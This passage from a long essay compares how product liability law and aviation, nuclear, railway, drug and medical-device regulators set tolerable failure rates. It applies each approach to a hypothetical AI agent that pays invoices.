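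Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many look likely to miss the deadline. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's survey of all 27 countries, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

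The new rules cover only products that reach the market after the changeover, but a substantial update can count as a new product. An agent that went on sale in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a major change of model.

### How far an agent resembles an appliance

Engineers can list most of the ways a dryer might fail because it has one job. An agent that reads email and moves money can take on too many tasks for anyone to make such a list. A reader's letter to The Irish Times, *Revised EU directive could protect against some AI risks* (2026), objects that nobody can guarantee that an AI system is correct or fully test it beforehand.

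Appliances also change slowly. BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2023), the British edition of the appliance standard, is based on an international text from 2020. A certifier can expect this year's dryers to match the sample it tested. An agent's provider may replace the underlying model several times a year, so a certificate would soon be out of date.

Dryer owners can reduce their own risk by cleaning the lint filter or staying home while the machine runs, but people have no such options when a company's agent draws on their accounts.

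Perhaps the largest difference is that people deliberately try to make agents fail. Lint disables a thermostat by accident, but criminals design invoices to deceive whoever pays them. Once a forgery works, they can send it thousands of times, so a failure rate of ten in a million last year is little assurance of a low rate next week. Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers to report a security flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This rule covers some of these attacks, but it doesn't cover an agent that simply confuses two suppliers, because that mistake involves no security flaw.

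On the other hand, people buy agents and dryers for much the same reason, to have a job done without watching it. A company that had to supervise every payment would gain little from its agent. It seems fair to expect a product sold for unattended use to be safe when unattended. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament making a similar comparison: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

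Liability also gives manufacturers a reason to improve their products without anyone having to choose a failure rate. If the provider of the payments agent had to refund every misdirected payment, it would gain from any safeguard that saved more in refunds than it cost. If its contract leaves those losses with the customer, the provider loses only some goodwill. A customer who wants the protection a dryer's owner has would need to negotiate for it.

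The rule that a product must stay safe after a fault may be the easiest part to apply to agents, because testers don't need to know how often the model fails. A tester could assume that a forged invoice has already deceived the agent and then see whether the money leaves the account. A payment limit that the agent cannot change, or the bank's own check of the account holder's name, might stop the payment. A second copy of the same model would be a poor safeguard, since a forgery that deceived the first could well deceive the second.

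## Airliners, reactors and railways with numerical limits

Proposals for governing AI often quote the numerical limits on failure that regulators use for airliners, nuclear reactors and railway signals. Most of these limits started from accident records. They differ in what counts as a failure and in the amount of use over which failures are counted.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

The best-known limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, traces it to the 1960s, when British officials were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. A new aircraft should therefore have less than one severe accident caused by its systems'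 design per ten million flight hours.

To check an aircraft against this total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on board and add up the results, which the officials found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total. A failure condition is a state such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever broken parts led to it. The calculation is:

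1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

This strict-looking result started from the accident record of earlier aircraft. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from a group of European regulators, explains that it seemed reasonable to require that system failures cause serious accidents no more often in new designs than they had in the past, which is a safety multiplier of 1. The regulators treated the risk people had accepted in the past as acceptable, much as Starr did, but they didn't plot it against any benefit.

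The JAA also concedes that the figure of 100 failure conditions is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 of them, each just within its limit, its systems alone could cause one catastrophe per million hours, which was the rate for all causes in the original record.

The limit applies to a single failure condition, though people often misread it as applying to the whole aircraft. Suppose an airline's fleet flies a million hours a year. At the limit, any one condition would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 years, but 100 such conditions would together cause one every ten years. The nine-tenths of severe accidents that have other causes would add to that. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

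Less severe failures may happen much more often, as the FAA's scale shows.

| Class of failure | Worst effect on passengers | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

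The airliner scale allows a failure that injures passengers to be 10,000 times as frequent as one that destroys the aircraft. If an AI agent mistakenly paid $10,000 to a stranger, nobody would be injured, so the failure would count as having no safety effect, and the scale sets no limit on how often such failures may occur.

Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the reliability of its parts, because measuring such a low rate directly would take billions of flight hours. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But the calculation is invalid if a burst tyre can cut the pipes of both systems. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, and it generally requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. A calculation that gives a low enough rate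 is also not sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The JAA says the method does not directly apply to software, because nobody can tell how many errors remain in a program after testing, or of what kind. The FAA accepts a disciplined development process for complex systems that engineers cannot test exhaustively, and the process must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to mistakes by pilots or mechanics.

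### A thousandth of the risk from other causes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals for nuclear power plants relative to the other risks that people nearby face. For an average person near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

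If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, a nuclear plant may add at most one in two million to a person's yearly risk of accidental death. If one in 500 dies of cancer each year, the plant may add at most one in 500,000 to the yearly risk of dying of cancer. Both limits are per person per year, so they stay the same however much electricity the plant produces.

The goal resembles the natural standard that appealed to Lederberg, except that it compares reactors with accidents that mostly come from human activity. American statistics count most drug overdoses as accidents, so a literal reading of the goal would allow reactors to become more dangerous as overdoses rose.

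A limit set as a percentage of other risks also suits some technologies better than others. A self-driving car replaces a human driver who would have had crashes too, so it can match the driver's record without making the roads more dangerous. The nuclear goal limits a plant's risk to a small addition to the risks its neighbours already face. Its two numerical limits give no credit for deaths that the reactor might prevent by replacing a coal plant. An agent that takes over payments from clerks is more like the car, while one that does something nobody did before is more like the reactor.

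The choice of 0.1 percent was a policy decision. The NRC's history of the goals lists earlier proposals from its own advisory committee and from three industry organisations, including the Electric Power Research Institute, which Chauncey Starr had founded. The commission's policy statement was not a regulation, but it influenced decisions such as whether to require improvements to existing plants.

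A yearly risk of one in two million is too small to observe, so plant owners have to calculate it. They trace what could follow from each initial fault and work backwards from each possible accident to its causes. The results can be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, compares two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which share a design and an owner. An accident at Watts Bar was first calculated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, and later only twice as likely. The group also says that a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric was much less reliable in practice than in theory. Whether a plant meets the goal could therefore depend on the assumptions used.

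### The British scheme of tolerable risk

The British scheme has two boundaries instead of one. It came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, whose 1986 report asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) describes a tolerable risk as one that people live with for its benefits, trusting that someone is controlling it, and an acceptable risk as one they would take more or less as it is.

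Risk above the upper boundary is intolerable, and operators of sites with major accident hazards must reduce it almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risk below the lower boundary is broadly acceptable, and an operator can usually justify it by following up-to-date standards and good practice. Between the two boundaries, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The figures are yearly risks of death for one person.

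| Yearly risk of death | Role in the scheme | Comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that a worker should bear | Work in the riskier jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that a member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | Accidents at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

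HSE took the figure for workers from accident records. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE then reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that this happened to match the risk from traffic. Starr had found that people accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, so HSE's factor of ten is far more lenient to industry than his.

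Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, suggested that the average risk to a plant's workers should be at most 1 in 5,000. HSE decided against this standard because the average depends on which workers the operator includes. If 100 workers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, adding 900 office staff who face none lowers the average to 1 in 10,000 without making anybody safer.

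Between the boundaries, British courts expect an operator to pay for a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 2,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed by it each year, which is an average of 0.04 deaths a year. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent 0.02 deaths a year, a benefit worth $180,000 if a statistical life is valued at $9 million. If the safeguard cost $250,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British rule would probably still require it. If it cost $5 million a year, the operator could probably refuse.

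The scheme also covers accidents large enough to harm society. HSE looked at the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the yearly chance of a flood overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. It also looked at the industrial sites on Canvey Island, where improvements had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. HSE concluded from these cases that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest risk of a major disaster that society would tolerate, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power because they had some choice about having it.

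HSE pointed out that the limit should consider the combined risk from a whole family of reactors. The 1988 version suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across all the reactors in a modern programme, would be just tolerable. With 20 reactors, that allows each one accident in 200,000 years. Similarly, if 1,000 companies use the same payments agent, a failure rate that each company finds tolerable may be too high for the banking system. Dividing the limit by 1,000 would not be enough, because a correlated failure could hit all the companies at once.

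HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond nuclear power. HSE had already cautioned that other industries need not have exactly the same limits, since people tolerate some hazards more easily than others.

Both countries are now revising their nuclear rules. *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026) reports that a British government taskforce found regulation had become more burdensome than the risks warranted. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. The reforms include revising the approach to tolerable risk, but *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. According to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (nuclear-news,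 2026), the nuclear regulator expected to publish new safety assessment principles in December.

In the United States, the dispute is over whether a limit is enough by itself. American rules cap radiation doses and require operators to keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" below the cap. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed keeping the cap and dropping the second requirement. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, who thinks the requirement was a fair idea but forced companies into ever stricter measures and left it unclear what counted as reasonable. Those are real drawbacks, but an operator that only has to stay under a cap has little reason to adopt even a cheap safeguard once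 it complies.

### At least as safe as the railway it replaces

A long-standing railway rule requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. French engineers call it GAMAB, from a phrase meaning "globally at least as good". The comparison covers total harm, so a new system can be worse in one respect if improvements in others make up for it. Suppose an old signalling system causes the deaths of four passengers and one track worker in ten years, and its replacement would cause the deaths of one passenger and two track workers. The new system passes because it would cause three deaths instead of five, even though it is twice as dangerous for track workers.

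*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out a more detailed procedure for significant changes to a railway. The company proposing the change first lists the reasonably foreseeable hazards. The company can then show that the risks are acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the new system with a reference system, or by estimating the risks explicitly. An independent assessor checks the work but may not dictate which method the company uses.

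A company can use a system as its reference only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and still qualifies for approval in the country concerned. The reference must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. If it meets all these requirements, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. Where the new system differs, the company must show that it is at least as safe as the reference, or add safeguards to deal with the differences.

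Requiring that the reference could still win approval guards against relying on accident records that were accepted only because there were no alternatives at the time. A signalling system from the 1950s may have decades of service and still be useless as a reference. The regulation also makes companies consider recent small changes together when deciding whether a new one is significant, which makes it harder for safety to slip a little with each version.

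By these conditions, the payments company's old rule-based software is probably a better reference than its clerks. It does the same job through the same connection to the bank, and its errors are easier to count. The agent misdirects ten payments in a million, so it would fail a comparison with the software, which misdirected two, even though it would beat the clerks' 40.

For companies that estimate risks explicitly, the regulation sets numerical targets for technical systems. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths should happen at most once in a billion operating hours. A failure that typically affects very few people but kills at least one should happen at most once in ten million hours. The European Commission states that nobody should use these as targets for a whole railway, and in a 2015 amendment it renamed them from "risk acceptance criteria" to "harmonised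 design targets" to distinguish them from the railway's overall risk.

Besides meeting a target, the company must use safety and quality processes to control what the regulation calls systematic failures, which recur whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions comes up. Many of an AI agent's mistakes, such as falling for a particular forgery, are likely to be systematic.

### Whether AI should meet the aviation figure

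Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that regulators should set the tolerable level of risk for AI through a democratic process, as they do in other dangerous industries. Until then, they want developers to justify any significant departure from those industries' norms. As an example, they present the aviation figure as a limit on catastrophic accidents, equivalent to one per 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. But the figure applies to only one failure condition, so the equivalent limit for all of an aircraft's systems together is one accident per 1,142 years or so.

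Even with this correction, the developer of an AI system that could kill as many people as a plane crash should have to explain why it should be allowed to do so more often than an aircraft's systems. But this reasoning doesn't support applying the figure to every agent, because aviation allows milder failures far more often. An hour of an agent's work is also a poor match for an hour of flight, since agents work at different speeds.

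A common objection is that setting such figures requires known failure modes, stable designs and long records. The British officials could divide their total by 100 because engineers could list an aircraft's main failure conditions. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems depend on their prompts, tools and the other software they interact with, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse these systems. An aircraft manufacturer also has to reassess safety when it modifies a design, which would be a heavy burden for a company that changes its agent's model every few months. The original figure of one accident per million hours came from years of flying, and agents have no comparable record.

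This objection is a convincing reason to doubt that a company could prove its language model fails less than once in a billion hours. The JAA thought nobody could assess such a claim even for ordinary flight software. But being unable to prove that an agent is safe is no reason to let it fail more often. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the same figure to a kind of aircraft without a long record, electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. Engineers can still list how a motor or a battery in these aircraft might fail, though, and they can keep one failure from causing another.

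Aviation's method is easier to apply to agents than its numerical limit. As with an appliance, the payments company could make sure that no single mistake sends money to a stranger. It could also divide the total number of failures it will tolerate among the kinds it knows about. If it will tolerate ten lost payments a year and knows of five ways to lose one, it could allow two a year for each.

That would leave no margin for failures the company hasn't thought of. HSE judged that human error and other factors it had trouble quantifying could make a large release from a well-designed reactor up to ten times as likely. If the payments company made the same allowance, it would have to design its agent to lose at most one payment a year to be reasonably confident of losing no more than ten.

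## Medicines and medical devices judged by benefit and risk

Regulators set no single limit on harm from medicines comparable to aviation's one in a billion. American regulators have kept a drug on sale that causes a brain infection in about one patient in 250, and the infection usually kills or disables. American health officials gave up a vaccine over a milder complication in one or two infants in 10,000. In each case, they weighed the harm against the benefit to a particular group of patients. Respondents to the 2013 survey wanted both antibiotics and vaccines to be somewhat safer.

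### What "safe" means for a medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a new drug safe and effective before a company can sell it. Every drug can do harm, so a company shows that its drug is safe by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks when people use it as labeled, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023).

How much risk the FDA tolerates depends on the disease and on what else patients could take. It is likely to tolerate less if safer treatments exist, or if the drug is a preventive medicine for people who may be healthy. It may accept more risk, and more uncertainty about the risk, from a drug for a serious disease with few or no treatments. By this reasoning, a payments agent would face a fairly strict limit on failures, because clerks and older software can already pay invoices. An agent that answered patients'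 questions at night in a district with no doctor on call might be allowed more mistakes.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks across all its intended patients. It may refuse a drug that some patients would gladly take, if most would gain little and nobody can identify those who would gain more. It can also limit approval to a smaller group for whom the benefits outweigh the risks.

### A vaccine for healthy infants

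In August 1998, the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999, an official reporting system had logged 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds in on itself. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then advised doctors to postpone using the vaccine, according to its *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates the added risk at one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. In October, the government's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation, and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

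On a simple count of cases, the vaccine's benefits would have exceeded its harms. Giving it to all of the roughly four million infants born in the United States each year would have caused 400 to 800 cases of intussusception. Rotavirus was putting 55,000 to 70,000 young children in hospital each year and killing 20 to 60, according to CDC's *Monitoring of Intussusception after RotaTeq Vaccination*. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half of those hospital stays, it would have prevented at least 34 for each case of intussusception it caused. Almost all infants with intussusception recover fully if doctors treat them promptly.

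The advisers believed that parents and doctors could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States with fluids given by mouth. The vaccine, however, was causing a serious condition in healthy infants who would otherwise have been at low risk of it.

The balance could be very different in countries where sick infants often go without such care. *Rotavirus Vaccine*, another CDC page, estimates that rotavirus killed 453,000 infants a year worldwide. About 130 million infants are born each year, so at two cases per 10,000, vaccinating all of them would cause 26,000 cases of intussusception. Even if all of those cases were fatal, a vaccine that prevented a tenth of the rotavirus deaths would prevent more deaths than it caused. A failure rate that is too high in one country could therefore be worth accepting in another.

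The trials before approval had shown a possible sign of the problem. Across trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, intussusception occurred in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants (5.0 per 10,000) and one of 4,633 who received a placebo (2.2 per 10,000). With so few cases, the difference could easily have been chance. A trial of the next rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in 71,725 infants found no significant increase (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*). If half of those infants received the vaccine, a risk as high as RotaShield's would have added only about four to seven cases.

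Americans still disagree about how widely to use these vaccines. KFF's *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* reports that a revised federal schedule stopped recommending rotavirus vaccine for every child and left the choice to parents and their doctors. A federal court put that schedule on hold on 16 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026).

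### A drug for people who are already ill

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and nerves. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later the manufacturer withdrew it because three trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, the drug returned in June 2006 for patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them.

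In the trials, one patient in 1,000 developed PML after an average of about 18 monthly doses, according to *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of recommendations for doctors. Because there were only a few cases, the true rate could have been from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. The central estimate was five to ten times RotaShield's rate, and PML is much worse than the harm RotaShield caused.

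But the benefit was also large, and it went to the people who took the risk. Over two years, 17 percent of patients on natalizumab had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29 percent on placebo, according to Biogen's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's official label. Patients on the drug averaged 0.22 relapses a year, compared with 0.67 on placebo. For every 1,000 patients treated for two years, that means about 120 fewer with a lasting increase in disability and 900 fewer relapses, against one expected case of PML. The FDA's advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back.

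The risk turned out to be higher than the trials suggested. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases by June 2015, or about four per 1,000 patients. One reason is that patients had been taking the drug for longer, which raises the risk. A rate per patient does not account for the length of treatment. The 359 cases and 279,000 patient-years of treatment recorded by spring 2013 give a rate of about 1.3 per 1,000 patient-years.

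Few patients have a risk close to that average. The drug's label lists a risk of one in 10,000 for people without antibodies to the virus that causes PML. For people who have the antibodies and previously took drugs that suppress the immune system, the risk is seven in 1,000 during the fifth and sixth years of treatment, or 70 times as high. Doctors can therefore use a blood test for the antibodies when deciding whether to recommend the drug to a patient.

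A payments company could sort its invoices in the same way. Suppose new suppliers receive 50,000 of its million payments but account for eight of the ten misdirected ones. The failure rate is then 160 per million for new suppliers and about two per million for the rest. The company could have its clerks pay new suppliers and let the agent pay the others, where it would be about as reliable as the old rule-based software.

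Natalizumab returned under a strict programme that allows only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres to handle it and requires every patient to enrol. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by FDA officials Jones and Katz, describes a checklist that staff complete before each infusion. If any answer is worrying, staff hold the infusion until the prescribing doctor gives specific permission. If a clinic doesn't return the checklist, the manufacturer generally sends no more of the drug for that patient.

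Following every patient helped the FDA discover that long treatment and earlier use of immunosuppressants raise the risk of PML. It is less clear whether the checklist prevents harm, since PML has no known cure. Jones and Katz ended their summary by asking whether it really helps.

### From the first trial to the pharmacy

A drug usually goes through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers test doses on a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit and common side effects in perhaps a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Natalizumab's phase 3 studies involved about 4,000 people, but only about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken it for a year or more when the FDA approved it.

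The payments company could follow a similar sequence. Its agent could start with imaginary money, then propose payments for a clerk to approve, and then handle a random half of the real invoices while clerks handle the other half. Without the random split, the company might give the agent the easier invoices and overestimate its skill. This trial would be much cheaper than a drug trial, but it could still miss a rare failure, as the RotaShield trials did.

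Regulators approve drugs for stated uses, and a regulator or the company itself could likewise approve the agent for paying invoices under $10,000 from existing suppliers. Doctors can prescribe a drug for uses not on its label, but the company's bank can refuse any payment outside the agent's approved range. The agent's label could give its failure rate for each kind of payment and list the tricks known to deceive it.

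Prescription is much harder to reproduce for AI agents. A doctor examines the patient, knows the alternatives and can lose a licence for carelessness. A manager who installs a payments agent works for the company that saves on wages, and has probably never met the suppliers who would be paid late if the agent failed.

Once a vaccine is released, the United States relies partly on doctors, parents and manufacturers to report suspected harm. Many of the reported illnesses have other causes, so the reports can only prompt a proper investigation. Iskander, Haber and colleagues describe how reports about the RotaShield vaccine had reached 112 by the end of 1999, and how more definitive studies confirmed its link to the reported illness. An agent's owner has a better option than waiting for complaints, because the agent can log every payment and the owner can check the log against the bank's records.

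An agent's frequent updates are harder to deal with, but the FDA has a partial solution for AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future updates and how it will test them, and the FDA can authorise those updates in advance. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorised in 2024.

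### How much worse a new drug may be

When a disease already has a treatment that saves lives, giving some patients a placebo may be unethical. Researchers then often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. A slightly less effective treatment may be acceptable if, for example, it is cheaper or easier to take.

Suppose an old drug cures 80 percent of patients and a placebo cures 50 percent. The drug's advantage is 30 percentage points, and regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of it, which would allow a loss of 15 points. If doctors would accept a loss of at most 10 points, the stricter figure applies and the margin is 10 points.

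In a trial with 500 patients in each group, the new drug cures 78 percent and the old one 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about seven points worse to three points better. The new drug passes because even seven points worse is within the margin. With only 100 patients in each group and the same cure rates, the interval would extend to 13 points worse, and the drug would fail.

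If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, and each is truly five points worse than the one before, the losses add up.

| Drug | Compared with | True cure rate | Loss in this comparison | Loss since drug A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Placebo (50%) | 80% | – | – |
| B | A | 75% | 5 points | 5 points |
| C | B | 70% | 5 points | 10 points |
| D | C | 65% | 5 points | 15 points |
| E | D | 60% | 5 points | 20 points |
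| F | E | 55% | 5 points | 25 points |
| G | F | 50% | 5 points | 30 points |

Every drug is within ten points of its comparator, yet drug G is no better than a placebo. Some of the drugs might fail their trials, because each result depends partly on chance. With 1,000 patients in each group, drug B would have about a three in four chance of passing.

Researchers call this gradual decline biocreep. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original trials against placebo. In the example, if no drug could be more than ten points worse than drug A, the floor would be 70 percent, and drug D, at 65 percent, should fail.

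*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined the margins in 174 trials. In the trials that counted successes and failures, the existing treatment succeeded in 82 percent of patients on average, and the median margin was ten percentage points. With those figures, a new treatment could fail in 28 percent of patients instead of 18 percent and still be within the margin.

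They then simulated the trials, assuming that 69 percent of new treatments were at least slightly worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56 percent chance of being worse. This suggests that the usual margins offer little protection. It doesn't prove that medicine has declined, because the result depends on the assumption and a treatment can be worse by an amount too small to matter.

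The margins can be looser still for implants. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that trials comparing brands of stents or heart valves often allowed an increase of more than 50% in bad outcomes. Many of these trials offered patients no clear advantage in return.

A carelessly run trial also makes it easier for a new drug to pass. If patients in both groups end up taking the same drug, the groups will have similar results whatever the new drug does. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10 percent of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. The payments company would have this problem if clerks quietly corrected the agent's mistakes during the trial.

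Comparing rates of rare failures takes very large trials. Suppose the company's clerks misdirect 40 payments in a million, and it wants to show that its agent misdirects fewer than 60. If the agent is as good as the clerks, the company would need about 1.6 million payments in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the agent's rate is below 60. That is over three years of the company's payments.

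### Devices that claim to resemble earlier devices

Most medical devices in the United States don't need clinical trials like those required for drugs. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device.

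*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced these comparisons for 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Surgeons implant such meshes to support weak tissue, as in a hernia repair. The meshes relied directly or indirectly on 400 earlier devices, through chains that averaged seven generations. Nearly all the devices went back to six meshes sold before 1976, when the law did not yet require manufacturers to prove that devices were safe and effective.

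Of the 74 new meshes with a recorded predicate, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. By the time of the recalls, manufacturers had already used these three as predicates for other meshes. A new mesh may not have the same flaw as its recalled ancestor, since its manufacturer may have changed the part that failed. Zargar and Carr accept that inherited flaws are hard to measure. But a manufacturer that relies on a new device's resemblance to an earlier one should have to explain why the new device doesn't share the earlier one's fault.

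The European railway rule is stricter on this point, because it accepts a reference system only if that system could still win approval today.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA has authorised most AI-enabled medical devices through the same procedure. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, including a record 335 in 2025. About 96 percent were 510(k) clearances. Only 21 went through premarket approval, which requires high-risk devices to have their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. Another 40 took the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate. Later devices can use a De Novo device as their predicate, and 22 of the 40 created product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices.

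The chains can grow quickly. Almarie and colleagues found that the predicates for devices cleared in 2024 had typically been on the market for 2.2 years, so a chain could pass through four or five generations in a decade. More than a third of the predicates did not use AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026), a study of intensive care, found a few devices whose predicates were meant for different conditions, parts of the body or types of image.

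Outsiders would struggle to notice a decline in accuracy along such a chain. Only 29 percent of the public summaries for 2024 gave both the share of ill patients the device detects and the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. According to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (2025), manufacturers had tested only 5 percent of radiology devices prospectively (on new cases as they arose) and 8 percent with a person working alongside the AI. Researchers have surveyed people about how accurate they want medical AI to be, but 510(k) clearance doesn't depend on the results.

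Recalls give some idea of how devices perform once they are on the market. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. The share recalled was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for those with one, but the difference was much less certain after adjusting for other device features. A recall requires someone to notice a problem, so a low recall rate could mean that devices are safe or that few people are checking.

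The procedure does save time. In 2024 the median 510(k) review of an AI-enabled device took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo. A slightly better image filter for a scanner probably doesn't need a new clinical trial. Most of these devices also give their results to a clinician, who can ignore them. An agent that acts on its own conclusions lacks that safeguard, so its maker is less justified in relying on its resemblance to an earlier product. If the payments company compares each new agent with an old system, it should use the same old system every time, with the failure rate measured at the start.

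### Who takes the risk and who benefits

A patient who starts natalizumab receives a written guide, talks to a doctor and signs a form, and she can stop if the drug doesn't help. Infants can't consent to a vaccine, but their parents decide for them and the infants get the protection. Unlike the patient and the parents, a supplier waiting for a $10,000 payment has had no say in whether the agent is used.

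The benefit also goes to someone other than those harmed. If the agent saves the company two dollars on each invoice, it saves $2 million a year against $100,000 in lost payments, a ratio that would look excellent in a drug trial. But if the company refuses to pay again, the suppliers who lose the money get none of the savings, so Fischhoff's objection to comparing totals applies here too.

Drug regulators sometimes consider harm to people other than the patient. When the FDA reviews opioid painkillers, it considers people who might misuse them or take them by accident, as well as the patients. Vaccines can also protect people who never receive them. But the judgement is still mainly about the patient, whereas for many AI agents the main issue would be harm to people other than the user.

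Replacing every lost payment within a day would make the two cases more alike, because the company would then bear most of the cost itself. Compensation works less well for an agent that gives a patient dangerous advice, because money can't undo the injury.

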